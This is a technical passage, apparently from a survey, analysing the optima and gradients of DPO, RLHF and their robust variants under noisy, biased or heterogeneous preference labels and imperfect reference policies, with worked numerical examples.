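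For any finite reward function, the RLHF objective has a single optimum that fixes the probability of every possible answer, including those no annotator has seen. This is an advantage over DPO that does not come from underfitting, but it depends on how well the reward model scores the unseen answers, and those scores are extrapolations.

Several methods add a term that acts on the probabilities directly. Jiang and colleagues reward the policy for keeping a high probability on the examples used to train the reference. Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic DPO adds the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. This term averages over answers from the reference policy and becomes infinite if the policy gives any of them zero probability, so the penalty for eliminating the rejected answer is no longer bounded. With a penalty weight of $\beta/\alpha$ and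 $\alpha > 1$, Fisch and colleagues show that the best margin for a single pair is $\log(\alpha - 1)$. At $\alpha = 10$ it is 2.2, which corresponds to a preference of 90 per cent. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) proves in a similar way that its variant of DPO has an optimum, by showing that the added term grows faster near the boundary than the rest of the loss can fall.

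The calculation for pessimistic DPO holds the chosen answer's probability fixed and computes the penalty only over answers in the preference pairs. It therefore guarantees a finite margin, but how much probability ends up on other text depends on the rest of the model.

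## What the proofs say about biased labels

When all annotators prefer the same response in a pair, DPO's rewards go to infinity, even if every label is correct. Biased labels are a separate problem, which remains even when annotators label each pair many times and disagree often enough to keep all the rewards finite.

Errors in the labels affect DPO in three ways, the first two of which it shares with RLHF. The best policy reproduces the labelled preferences, including their bias. Training gives the most weight to pairs on which the policy disagrees with the label, so wrong labels have the most influence. Unlike in RLHF, developers have no explicit reward model to inspect and correct before they train the policy.

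### The optimum matches the labels

Suppose that annotators compare every pair of answers to a prompt equally often, and write $\tilde p(a \succ b)$ for the share of recorded labels that favour answer $a$ over answer $b$. If the policy can give each answer any probability, setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} \tilde p(a \succ b).$$

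The left side adds up the wins that the implicit rewards predict for $a$, and the right side adds up its wins in the labels. At the optimum, every answer's predicted win rate therefore equals its recorded one. With only two answers, the condition reduces to $m = \log\frac{\tilde p}{1 - \tilde p}$, which has no term for the quality of the answers.

Suppose that annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time. The optimal margin is then $\log(0.6/0.4) = \log 1.5 \approx 0.41$ in favour of the longer answer, whereas an unbiased margin would be 0. To produce this margin, the policy must move its log-probability gap by $0.41/\beta$, which multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $1.5^{1/\beta}$, a large factor when $\beta$ is small.

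| $\beta$ | Odds of the longer answer multiplied by | Its probability if the reference favours neither |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, derive the general form of DPO's optimum. If annotators choose between two answers with probabilities proportional to some distribution $p^*(y)$, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^*(y)^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, $p^*(y)$ is raised to the tenth power.

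This exaggeration is useful when preferences reflect quality. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant, which should favour the rare high-quality code in its training data over the typical mistakes. But the labels do not separate quality from length, and collecting more of them would only estimate the 60 per cent more precisely.

The bias can also outweigh a real difference in quality. Suppose the shorter answer is slightly better, so that unbiased annotators would choose it 55 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy's odds would move by a factor of 7.4 towards the shorter answer. With the length bias added to the reward, annotators choose the longer answer 55 per cent of the time, and the odds move by a factor of 7.8 towards the longer answer.

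### Random noise and systematic bias

Random label noise has a milder effect. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels flip regardless of content, a true preference $p$ becomes

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big).$$

Flipping 10 per cent of labels lowers a preference of 0.9 to 0.82 and the optimal margin from 2.20 to 1.52. The preferred answer stays ahead as long as the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2. The same holds for a larger set of answers that annotators compare equally often, because the noise moves every win rate towards 1/2 by the same proportion, preserving their order.

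Systematic bias can reverse the order of preference at an error rate where random errors would not. Suppose unbiased annotators would choose the shorter of two answers 60 per cent of the time, but biased annotators mark the longer one in a fifth of those cases. Then 12 per cent of the labels are wrong, and the longer answer wins 52 per cent of all comparisons. If the same 12 per cent of errors had fallen at random, the shorter answer would still have won about 58 per cent.

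The comparison assumes many labels per pair. With one label per pair, random errors can cancel out only across different pairs, to the extent that the network treats those pairs alike. Errors that favour length do not cancel out across pairs either, because they push in the same direction on every prompt.

### The pull of a wrong label

At the start of training every pair has a weight of 1/2, so wrong labels count as much as right ones. Wrong labels count for more once the policy has learned from the rest of the data. Suppose it has reached a margin of 3 on a group of similar pairs. A correct label in that group then has a weight of $\sigma(-3) \approx 0.05$, while a flipped one has a weight of $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$, about 20 times as much. For a margin of $m$, the ratio is $e^m$. Rafailov and colleagues describe the weight as higher when the implicit reward is wrong, but "wrong" here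 means contrary to the label. The gradient doesn't distinguish a wrong label from a difficult pair that the policy has yet to learn.

This weighting is how training reaches the optimum described above. If one label in ten is wrong, the right and wrong labels balance when $0.9\,\sigma(-m) = 0.1\,\sigma(m)$, which happens at $m = \log 9$. Each wrong label then gets nine times the weight of each right one, so the mislabelled tenth of the pairs supplies half of the total weight. The weighting therefore adds no further bias to the optimum, but it matters for a network large enough to memorise individual pairs, because late in training the mislabelled pairs offer the largest remaining reductions in loss.

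Explicit reward models train on the same logistic loss as DPO, so wrong labels affect them just as strongly. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) does not solve this problem either. Its gradient is proportional to the distance between the margin and the target of 1/2, so it grows without limit as the policy disagrees more strongly with a label.

### Two corrections for random noise

Two standard corrections assume that noise flips each label with the same probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$ and that developers know $\varepsilon$. The ordinary DPO loss on a pair is $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$. If the label is wrong, the correct loss is $\ell(-m)$.

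Label smoothing mixes the two possibilities in proportion to their probabilities:

$$\ell_{\text{c}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) credits this method, conservative DPO, to a 2023 proposal by Mitchell. The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin $m$ is $\varepsilon - \sigma(-m)$, which is zero when $\sigma(m) = 1 - \varepsilon$. A pair whose labels all agree therefore has a finite optimal margin, $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.20 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Above that margin the gradient changes sign, as IPO's does above its target.

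Conservative DPO keeps margins from growing without bound, but it doesn't recover the true preference. Label noise pulls the observed preference towards 0.5, and with many labels per pair, the optimum of conservative DPO pulls it closer again by the same factor. If 10% of labels are flipped, a true preference of 0.9 appears in the labels as 0.82, and smoothing lowers it to 0.756.

Chowdhury and colleagues instead look for a loss that equals the clean loss on average. A pair whose clean label gives the margin $m$ appears in the noisy data with margin $m$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and with margin $-m$ with probability $\varepsilon$. The new loss $\ell_{\text{r}}$ must therefore satisfy

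$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_{\text{r}}(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{r}}(-m) = \ell(m)$$

for every $m$, including negative values. Writing the equation once for $m$ and once for $-m$ gives two equations in two unknowns, and their solution is

$$\ell_{\text{r}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

This is robust DPO. With many labels, its optimum corresponds to a preference of $(\tilde p - \varepsilon)/(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, which exactly undoes the noise, turning 0.82 back into 0.9.

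The minus sign causes a problem on a unanimous pair, where the robust loss falls without limit as $m$ grows, because $\ell(m)$ goes to zero while $\ell(-m)$ grows like $m$. The ordinary DPO loss never falls below zero. The gradient weight for robust DPO is $\sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ never drops below 0.125. In the one-pair example of the previous section, robust DPO would reach a margin of 5 in about 240 updates and 10 in about 640, compared with 1,500 and 220,000 for ordinary DPO.

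A third option is to fit the probability of the noisy label directly, with the loss $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\sigma(-m)]$. Chowdhury and colleagues object that its average differs from the clean loss. However, *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that it has the same minimiser as the clean loss if the flip probabilities are accurate. The table compares the optimal margins of the four losses at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The true margin in the middle column is 2.20.

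| Loss | Labels split 82 to 18 | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1.52 | infinite |
| Conservative DPO | 1.13 | 2.20 |
| Robust DPO | 2.20 | infinite, with a loss of minus infinity |
| Noisy-label likelihood | 2.20 | infinite |

Only conservative DPO has a finite optimum for a single label, but it is also the furthest from the truth when there are many labels. The robust correction can also have a finite optimum if the underlying loss is quadratic. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the correction also applies to IPO. Applying it moves IPO's target from 1/2 to $\frac{1}{2(1-2\varepsilon)}$, or 0.625 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

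Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee for robust DPO assumes that the parameters and the policy's scores stay within fixed limits, which keeps the loss bounded, and that the supervised model covers the relevant features of the answers. Under these conditions, the bound on the policy's error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so matching the accuracy of clean data takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise levels of 20 to 40 per cent in preference data, which would mean about 3 to 25 times as many pairs. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) includes the dynamics of training in its analysis and also finds that performance on new data worsens as noise increases, at a rate that depends on the structure of the data.

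Robust DPO does not reduce the effect of wrong labels. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that it updates more aggressively than DPO whether a label is right or wrong, and that it performs better on average because most labels are right.

### Errors that depend on content

Flipping labels at a constant rate leaves a 50 per cent preference at 50 per cent. If labellers prefer the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, robust and conservative DPO therefore both treat that preference as real. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, robust DPO corrects it upwards to 62.5 per cent. With $\beta = 0.1$, this shifts the odds towards the longer answer by a factor of 165, compared with 58 under standard DPO. Conservative DPO reduces the factor to 25, but it would do the same to a genuine 60 per cent preference for quality.

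Xu and colleagues let the flip probability vary from pair to pair. They estimate it by logistic regression from the answers' lengths, log-probabilities under the policy, and implicit rewards. This addresses the problem that wrong labels have the most influence on training. If the estimated flip probability is 0.1 and the policy gives the recorded label a probability of only 1 per cent, ordinary DPO weights the pair at 0.99, while Xu and colleagues' formula weights it at 0.07. The same rule would also give little weight to a correct label that contradicts a bias the policy has already learned.

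The method still can't represent the length bias in the example, because its features don't depend on the order of the answers. It uses the size of the difference in length, but not which answer is longer. Each pair therefore has one flip probability that applies equally in both directions, so the preference between two equally good answers again stays at 50 per cent. The theoretical guarantees also depend on each other. The policy is consistent if the flip model is accurate, and Xu and colleagues prove that the flip model converges if the policy's predictions are already correct.

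A better flip model would not remove the underlying difficulty, which is that the labels reveal only the combination of reward and bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) makes this precise for a model in which each annotator has a bias towards some attribute of the answers. Let $d(y)$ be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and let annotator $k$ choose $y$ over $y'$ with log-odds

$$r(y) - r(y') + \theta_k\,\big(d(y) - d(y')\big).$$

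Adding a constant $c$ to every $\theta_k$ and subtracting $c\,d(y)$ from every reward leaves this expression unchanged. Records of who labelled what can therefore show how annotators differ, provided that common comparisons link them, but not the bias they all share. Suppose one annotator picks the longer of two otherwise similar answers 70 per cent of the time and another does so 60 per cent of the time. The labels would look the same whether length was really worth 0.41 and the annotators had biases of 0.44 and 0, or length was worth nothing and their biases were 0.85 and 0.41.

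*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that an annotator's bias changes with their state during the work. A single bias value per annotator would miss such changes. Separating bias from reward requires information beyond the preference labels, such as expert judgement that certain pairs are equally good.

### Guarding against the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation specifies how far the true distribution might lie from the data and minimises the loss for the worst distribution within that range, without modelling the errors themselves. When the range covers prompts and answers as well as labels, the method can optimise for text that rarely occurs, and the worst case is hard to compute. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the method only to the labels.

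DPO-PRO starts from an estimate $q$ of the share of people who prefer one answer. It allows the true share to differ from $q$ by up to $\Delta = \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$, where $\rho$ sets the degree of caution. The worst case is always the share in this range that most contradicts the policy's current preference. Since $\ell(-m) - \ell(m) = m$, the robust loss equals the ordinary loss plus $\Delta\,|m|$, as long as $q \pm \Delta$ stays between 0 and 1. This penalty shrinks the optimal margin, and makes it zero when the range around $q$ includes 1/2. With $\rho = 0.05$, a 60 per cent preference has a range of 49 to 71 per cent, so its optimal margin is 0. A 90 per cent preference keeps a margin of 1.61 instead of 2.20.

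DPO-PRO would thus remove the length bias in the example, along with every genuine preference of the same strength. It also needs several votes per pair or a graded score from a model. If a pair has only one binary label, $q$ is 0 or 1, the range has no width, and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first, which requires developers to choose an error rate, as conservative DPO does.

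In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) protect groups of annotators instead. They minimise the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest loss, and add the group's identity to the prompt so that the policy can answer each group differently. They prove that the resulting game between the policy and the group weights has an equilibrium when the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features.

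If the prompt does not identify the group, the objective forces a compromise between groups. When 80 per cent of annotators always prefer answer A and the rest always prefer B, ordinary DPO settles at a margin of $\log 4$ for A, while the worst-group loss is smallest at a margin of 0. Ramesh and colleagues concede that their objective may be too conservative and lower average performance. The objective also does not protect against a bias that every group shares, because reproducing that bias lowers every group's loss.

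### Wrong models of the annotator

The results so far assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with some error added. Dumoulin and colleagues study what happens when annotators choose in a different way, which they call annotator misspecification. Their result that DPO's optimum is the reference times $p^*(y)^{1/\beta}$ assumes that annotators compare the answers directly. If annotators instead judge how much each answer improves on what the reference would produce, exactly as DPO's formula assumes, the optimum is $p^*$ itself. The same labels can therefore imply different ideal policies, depending on what the annotators meant by them.

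The choice of model matters especially when answers differ in length. Dumoulin and colleagues built a synthetic annotator from a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. If this annotator chooses sentences in proportion to their probability, it chooses sentences of up to 20 tokens over those of 30 or more about 97 per cent of the time, even though the language model almost never generates short sentences. Short texts nearly always score higher because they have fewer tokens. If the annotator instead compares average log-probabilities per token, it chooses the short sentences only 5 per cent of the time.

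Another mismatch arises when a model with one reward function learns from several people. In a simulation, one annotator likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee, and the data do not record who made each choice. The trained model serves lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoys.

The condition on win rates explains how this can happen. Suppose that temperatures are evenly spaced from −10 to 10, the two favourites are at −2.5 and 2.5, and the annotators are equally common and always choose the coffee closer to their favourite. Lukewarm coffee at 0 wins 75 per cent of its comparisons with either annotator. Iced coffee at −2.5 wins all of its comparisons with one annotator and half with the other, which also averages 75 per cent. Every temperature between the two favourites has the same average, so they all get the same reward, and DPO leaves their relative probabilities as they were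 in the reference model.

Dumoulin and colleagues found the same pattern in a small language model. They trained it on labels from two synthetic annotators, one favouring short sentences and the other long ones, and it wrote medium-length sentences far more often than either annotator's own model did. When the labels came from a single annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. Every label in the mixed dataset matched the preferences of the annotator who gave it, so correcting for flipped labels would not have helped.

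### Annotators with different aims

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed. It proves that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a reward model orders answers by their average win rate, as in the voting rule called the Borda count. DPO with an unrestricted policy minimises the same loss, so its implicit rewards have the same order.

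The Borda count measures how many people prefer an answer, but not directly how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 per cent of users each lose 1 unit of utility from seeing this information, and the other 20 per cent each gain 10. Including it has an expected benefit of 1.2 units per user, but the labels favour leaving it out by 80 to 20, a reward margin of $\log 4$. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO would multiply the odds against mentioning the grant by $4^{10}$, about a million.

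No method that uses only these comparisons could do better in general. If the low-income students gained 2 units instead of 10, every label would be the same, but leaving the information out would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the order of expected utilities from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons it has. They also prove that the learned order is correct if the hidden context adds an independent error with the same well-behaved distribution to the utility of every answer. Such errors are close to random noise, and the condition fails when annotators differ systematically in what they want.

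Under the Borda count, voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, so annotators who understand the system have a reason to exaggerate.

### What an explicit reward model would change

Most of these results apply equally to RLHF. An explicit reward model trained on the length-biased labels learns the same advantage of 0.41, and the optimal RLHF policy at $\beta = 0.1$ shifts the odds by the same factor of 58. Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem is itself about reward models, and Chowdhury and colleagues note that their correction for random flips works for reward models as well as DPO.

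Researchers can still examine a reward model before any policy learns from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues found a problem this way, using a public dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7 per cent of these prompts, compared with 25.1 per cent for a model trained on both sets of labels.

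They then trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each answer. The spread was wider for the combined data, a sign of hidden context, although the models had no record of which instructions each annotator had followed. Ranking answers by a very low quantile reduced the rate to 13.4 per cent in the better of two versions, with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. These results are for reward model scores and do not show how much safer a policy trained on those scores would be.

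Access to a reward model is not enough to identify which of its preferences are mistaken. *BA-DPO*'s result applies here too, since a model that scores long answers highly may have learned either a bias or a real preference. Fisch and colleagues recommend training the policy to match an explicit reward model, but they acknowledge that this requires a reliable reward model, which must be learned from the same potentially noisy labels. They partly address this by training against a family of plausible reward models and optimising for the worst case among them.

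DPO also allows some of the same checks. Its implicit reward is easy to compute for any answer once a trial run has finished, so developers can look for a preference for length and then train again. If they know the size of the bias $b$, they can add it to the margin during training and minimise $-\log\sigma(m + b)$ when the chosen answer is longer and $-\log\sigma(m - b)$ when it is shorter. With $b = \log 1.5$, the added term fully explains the 60 per cent preference in the example, and the optimal margin returns to 0. Finding and testing such a correction takes less compute with an explicit reward model, because developers can do it before the most compute-intensive part of training begins.

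## What the proofs say about the reference policy

In DPO, a policy starts from the reference policy and moves away from it by an amount that depends on the labels. It can therefore end up favouring the worse answer in a pair even when the labels are accurate and numerous enough to keep every reward finite. The reference also matters for answers that it rarely gives or that the data leave out, and for pipelines in which each trained policy becomes the next reference.

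### The inherited gap

The optimal policy is the reference reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Taking logarithms for both answers in a pair and subtracting gives

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta r = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

The optimal policy's log-probability gap between two responses is the reference policy's gap plus a correction. The correction depends only on the difference in reward and on $\beta$, so it is no larger for a pair that the reference ranks badly wrong than for one it ranks correctly.

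Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the better answer's reward is higher by 1, so that annotators choose it 73 times in 100. The correction is 10 nats.

| | Mildly wrong reference | Badly wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference gap | −3 | −20 |
| Optimal gap | +7 | −10 |
| Odds of the better answer, reference | 1 to 20 | 1 to 485 million |
| Odds of the better answer, optimum | 1,100 to 1 | 1 to 22,000 |
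| Reward margin at the optimum | 1 | 1 |

In both cases the average loss falls from 0.693 to its minimum of 0.582. But with the badly wrong reference, the resulting policy gives the worse answer 22,000 times as often as the better one, even though the margin is positive.

Gaps this large arise easily in long texts. If a model gives each token a probability of about $1/e$, an answer 20 tokens longer than the other in its pair has a log-probability about 20 nats lower, whatever its quality. Yang and colleagues estimate that the correction is too small to reverse the reference model's preference in 45.5 per cent of pairs, for one instruction-tuned Llama 3 model and one dataset.

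### What a smaller β costs

Lowering $\beta$ until the correction outweighs the gap can repair this. For the gap of −20, any value below 0.05 is low enough. But the same $\beta$ applies to every prompt, including those on which the reference was already good.

Hu and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for a broad family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. They define an ideal policy as one that gives answers probability in proportion to people's preferences. They then divide prompts into a group where the reference policy already matches the ideal and a group where it is far from it. Under mild assumptions about the data, if minimising the loss brings the trained policy closer to the ideal on the second group, it must also move the policy away from the ideal on the first.

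The identity shows why. If 73 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, the ideal gap is 1. In the table, one prompt starts at that gap and another at −20.

| $\beta$ | Good prompt, starting at 1 | Bad prompt, starting at −20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −19 |
| 0.1 | 11 | −10 |
| 1/21 | 22 | 1 |

No value of $\beta$ corrects the policy on the bad prompt without also changing it on the good one. How much this matters depends on how the policy should ideally behave. At a gap of 11, the policy gives the better answer 99.998 per cent of the time, which is worse by Hu and colleagues' standard but an improvement for a developer who always wants the better answer. A small $\beta$ still has a drawback for that developer, because it magnifies biases in the labels as much as real preferences. RLHF has the same limitation, since its optimum satisfies the same identity.

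### The claim that equivalence is conditional

Yang and colleagues draw a larger conclusion. They argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives every chosen answer more probability than its rejected rival, so that $\delta_{\pi^*} > 0$. By the identity, this requires

$$\delta_{\text{ref}} > -\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

for every pair in the data. In the example above the threshold is −10, so the reference with a gap of −3 meets the condition and the one with a gap of −20 does not.

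Yang and colleagues say that when a reference fails the condition, DPO training can get stuck in an "undesirable solution space", the set of policies with $\delta_{\text{ref}} < \delta_\pi < 0$. Every such policy has a lower loss on the labelled pair than the reference, yet still favours the rejected answer. They add that the gradient weakens as $\delta_\pi$ approaches zero, which makes the region hard to leave.

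They also compare DPO with margin ranking, a method for training search engines and other ranking systems. A margin ranking loss is $\max(0,\, t - (s_w - s_l))$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected items. It falls to zero once the preferred item leads by the target $t$. Yang and colleagues show that as $\beta$ grows,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;\to\; \max(0,\; \delta_{\text{ref}} - \delta_\pi).$$

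The target for the policy's gap is therefore the reference's gap, which is negative whenever the reference favours the rejected answer. The policy starts out equal to the reference, so in this limit it is already on target before training begins. The comparison shows that DPO measures progress from the reference rather than from zero, but it is loose at the values of $\beta$ that developers use. At $\beta = 0.1$ the left-hand side starts at 6.9 instead of 0, and the gradient keeps pushing the gap well past the target.

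### Where the argument breaks down

The claim of conditional equivalence contradicts Proposition 4 of Azar and colleagues, mentioned earlier, by which DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whenever the optimal rewards are finite. To prove this, let $\pi_r$ be the optimal policy for any reward function $r$. The implicit rewards of $\pi_r$ differ from $r$ only by a constant for each prompt, so the DPO loss of $\pi_r$ equals the Bradley-Terry loss of $r$. Conversely, every policy $\pi$ is optimal for some reward, namely $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Now suppose $r$ minimises the Bradley-Terry loss. If a policy had a lower DPO loss than $\pi_r$, its reward would have a lower Bradley-Terry loss than $r$, which is impossible. The proof doesn't depend on the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$ and requires only that the reference policy give every answer some probability.

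Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$. They say DPO and RLHF differ in their optima. The DPO loss on a labelled pair always falls as $\delta_\pi$ rises, so DPO's optimum is infinite, while RLHF's is finite and may be negative. But this compares DPO on unanimous labels with RLHF on the true reward, and the difference does not depend on the reference policy. With a reference gap of +20, which easily meets their condition, the RLHF optimum in the example would be +30 and the DPO optimum on unanimous labels would still be infinite.

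Their formal proof has the same flaw. It starts from the RLHF optimum, makes the chosen answer slightly more likely and the rejected one slightly less likely, and shows that the DPO loss falls. This step works for any reference, so it would prove that the RLHF optimum never minimises the DPO loss, even in the cases where the other half of the theorem proves that it does. The two halves conflict because the one for good references assumes labels that split in the proportions the Bradley-Terry model predicts, while the one for bad references counts only labels that favour the chosen answer.

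With labels split 73 to 27, raising the margin from 1 to 2 lowers the loss on the majority's labels from 0.313 to 0.127 but raises it on the minority's from 1.313 to 2.127. The average loss rises from 0.582 to 0.665. The best margin is 1 for any reference, so a reference gap of −20 leads to a policy gap of −10 under both RLHF and DPO. Yang and colleagues concede that RLHF's optimum also favours the rejected answer here. This undercuts their description of RLHF as seeking absolute alignment with human preferences and DPO as seeking an advantage relative to the reference, because both optima depend on the reference in the same way.

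Every pair starts with a gradient weight of 1/2, however bad the reference is. After that, the weight depends only on how far the gap $\delta_\pi$ has moved, so it doesn't change in any special way at $\delta_\pi = 0$. Yang and colleagues' claim that a very negative reference gap makes the gradient small therefore also needs correcting.

A policy that starts further below zero takes longer to reach it. In the earlier gradient-flow table for a unanimous pair at $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that starts at −20 reaches zero after 84 updates, while one that starts at −100 needs about 220,000. A larger $\beta$ slows this further. At $\beta = 0.5$, a policy that starts at −20 needs about 8,800 updates. A training run of ordinary length could therefore leave some pairs in the undesirable region even if their labels were unanimous. If annotators disagree, however, a policy that stops short of zero may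 already have reached the optimum.

### Visible and hidden failures

In another appendix, Yang and colleagues reply to the point about RLHF. They argue that RLHF's failures are visible, and that developers can trace them to an excessive penalty or a poor reward model and correct them, whereas DPO's loss curve does not show when something is wrong.

The argument about the penalty does not distinguish the methods, since developers can change $\beta$ in both. The argument about visibility is stronger. Reinforcement learning generates text throughout training and records its average reward, so a policy that kept producing the worse answer would have a low average. DPO's loss and its share of positive margins both measure change from the reference, so they can improve even while the policy still favours the worse answer. Developers can detect this by recording how often $\delta_\pi$ itself is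 positive, which takes little extra computation because DPO already computes the log-probabilities of both answers.

A negative gap between two particular texts is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the policy behaves badly. Suppose a policy spreads 90 per cent of its probability evenly over 1,000 good wordings and puts the other 10 per cent on one bad stock reply. The gap between any good wording and the stock reply is $\log(0.0009/0.1) \approx -4.7$, yet the policy gives a good answer nine times in ten. This is also a reason to doubt that $\delta_{\pi^*} > 0$ is the right test of alignment.

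In the same appendix, Yang and colleagues address a different objection, that tying a policy to its reference prevents it from finding better solutions. They answer that every method derived from the RLHF objective shares this limit. The same answer applies to the inherited gap. Their theory supports the claims that a bad reference can outweigh correct labels and that the usual DPO statistics do not show it, but it does not support the further claim that a bad reference makes DPO and RLHF diverge.

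### Overriding the reference

Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a large gap on each labelled pair. In the resulting loss, the policy has to exceed an extra margin:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(m - \gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The extra margin is larger for answers that are less likely under the reference model, and it becomes enormous for long texts. If an answer has a log-probability of −200, then $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is about $10^{87}$. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the setting in the main experiments, every such pair would keep a weight of 1 at any margin that training could reach. The loss would then amount to the unweighted objective that made Rafailov and colleagues' model repeat the word "when". The experiments presumably used rescaled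 probabilities, which the formula omits.

A second version, E-CPOC, requires $\delta_\pi$ to reach at least some positive $\gamma$ on every pair. Its loss contains a smoothed form of $\max(0, \gamma - \delta_{\text{ref}})$. Without the smoothing, the quantity inside the logistic function simplifies to

$$\beta\,\big(\delta_\pi - \max(\delta_{\text{ref}}, \gamma)\big),$$

so E-CPOC is essentially DPO with every reference gap below $\gamma$ raised to $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$, the pair that started at −20 would end at +11 instead of −10. Yang and colleagues do not report any experiments with E-CPOC.

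Raising the reference gap removes the reference's influence whether the reference is good or bad. Suppose the reference has a gap of −20 because the answer marked as chosen really is worse, and 73 per cent of annotators preferred it only for its length. DPO would end at −10 and still favour the better answer, while E-CPOC would end at +11 and favour the worse one, as the annotators did. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing the labels more strictly may amplify the biases in them.

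### Answers that the reference or the data leave out

The optimal policy never produces an answer that has zero probability under the reference, because multiplying zero by any finite factor gives zero. Language models rarely give an answer zero probability, but a very small probability has much the same effect. Suppose that the good answers have a combined reference probability of one in a billion, and that all other answers have the same, lower reward. For the good answers to make up half of the policy's output, their reward must be higher by $\beta \log 10^9$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is 2.07, which means annotators must prefer them to the other answers 89 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 0.5$ annotators must prefer them 99.997 per cent of the time.

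Reinforcement learning has a further difficulty with such answers, because it learns from text the policy generates, and the policy would have to generate about a billion answers to produce one. DPO can learn from an answer written by a person or another model, but it loses this advantage when developers sample the pairs from the reference policy.

The data can also leave out answers that the reference gives often. The reference enters the DPO loss only through $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ for each labelled pair, so the loss does not tie the policy to the reference on any other answer. The same is true of IPO, so it has infinitely many optima in the three-answer counterexample from Azar and colleagues, where annotators never compare the third answer with the others. In general, if the comparisons link a prompt's possible answers into $c$ separate groups and the optimal rewards are finite, either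 loss fixes the ratios of the policy's probabilities within each group but leaves $c - 1$ free parameters for how probability is split between groups. With one labelled pair per prompt, almost every possible answer is a group of its own.

The missing comparisons can matter a good deal. In the counterexample with a unanimous preference and $\beta = 1$, the third answer's probability under IPO's intended objective would be 0.23 if it lost to both others and 0.44 if it beat both. With one adjustable score per answer, training doesn't change the third score, and the probability is 0.33 in either case. The reference thus restrains the probabilities of unseen answers only because training starts from it, and this restraint can fail when answers share parameters, as in the bag-of-words model.

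Yang and colleagues extend their results from single pairs to whole policies by assuming that the comparisons for each prompt link all its answers in the dataset. This determines the ratios among those answers but does not constrain texts outside the dataset.

### The effect of one stray label

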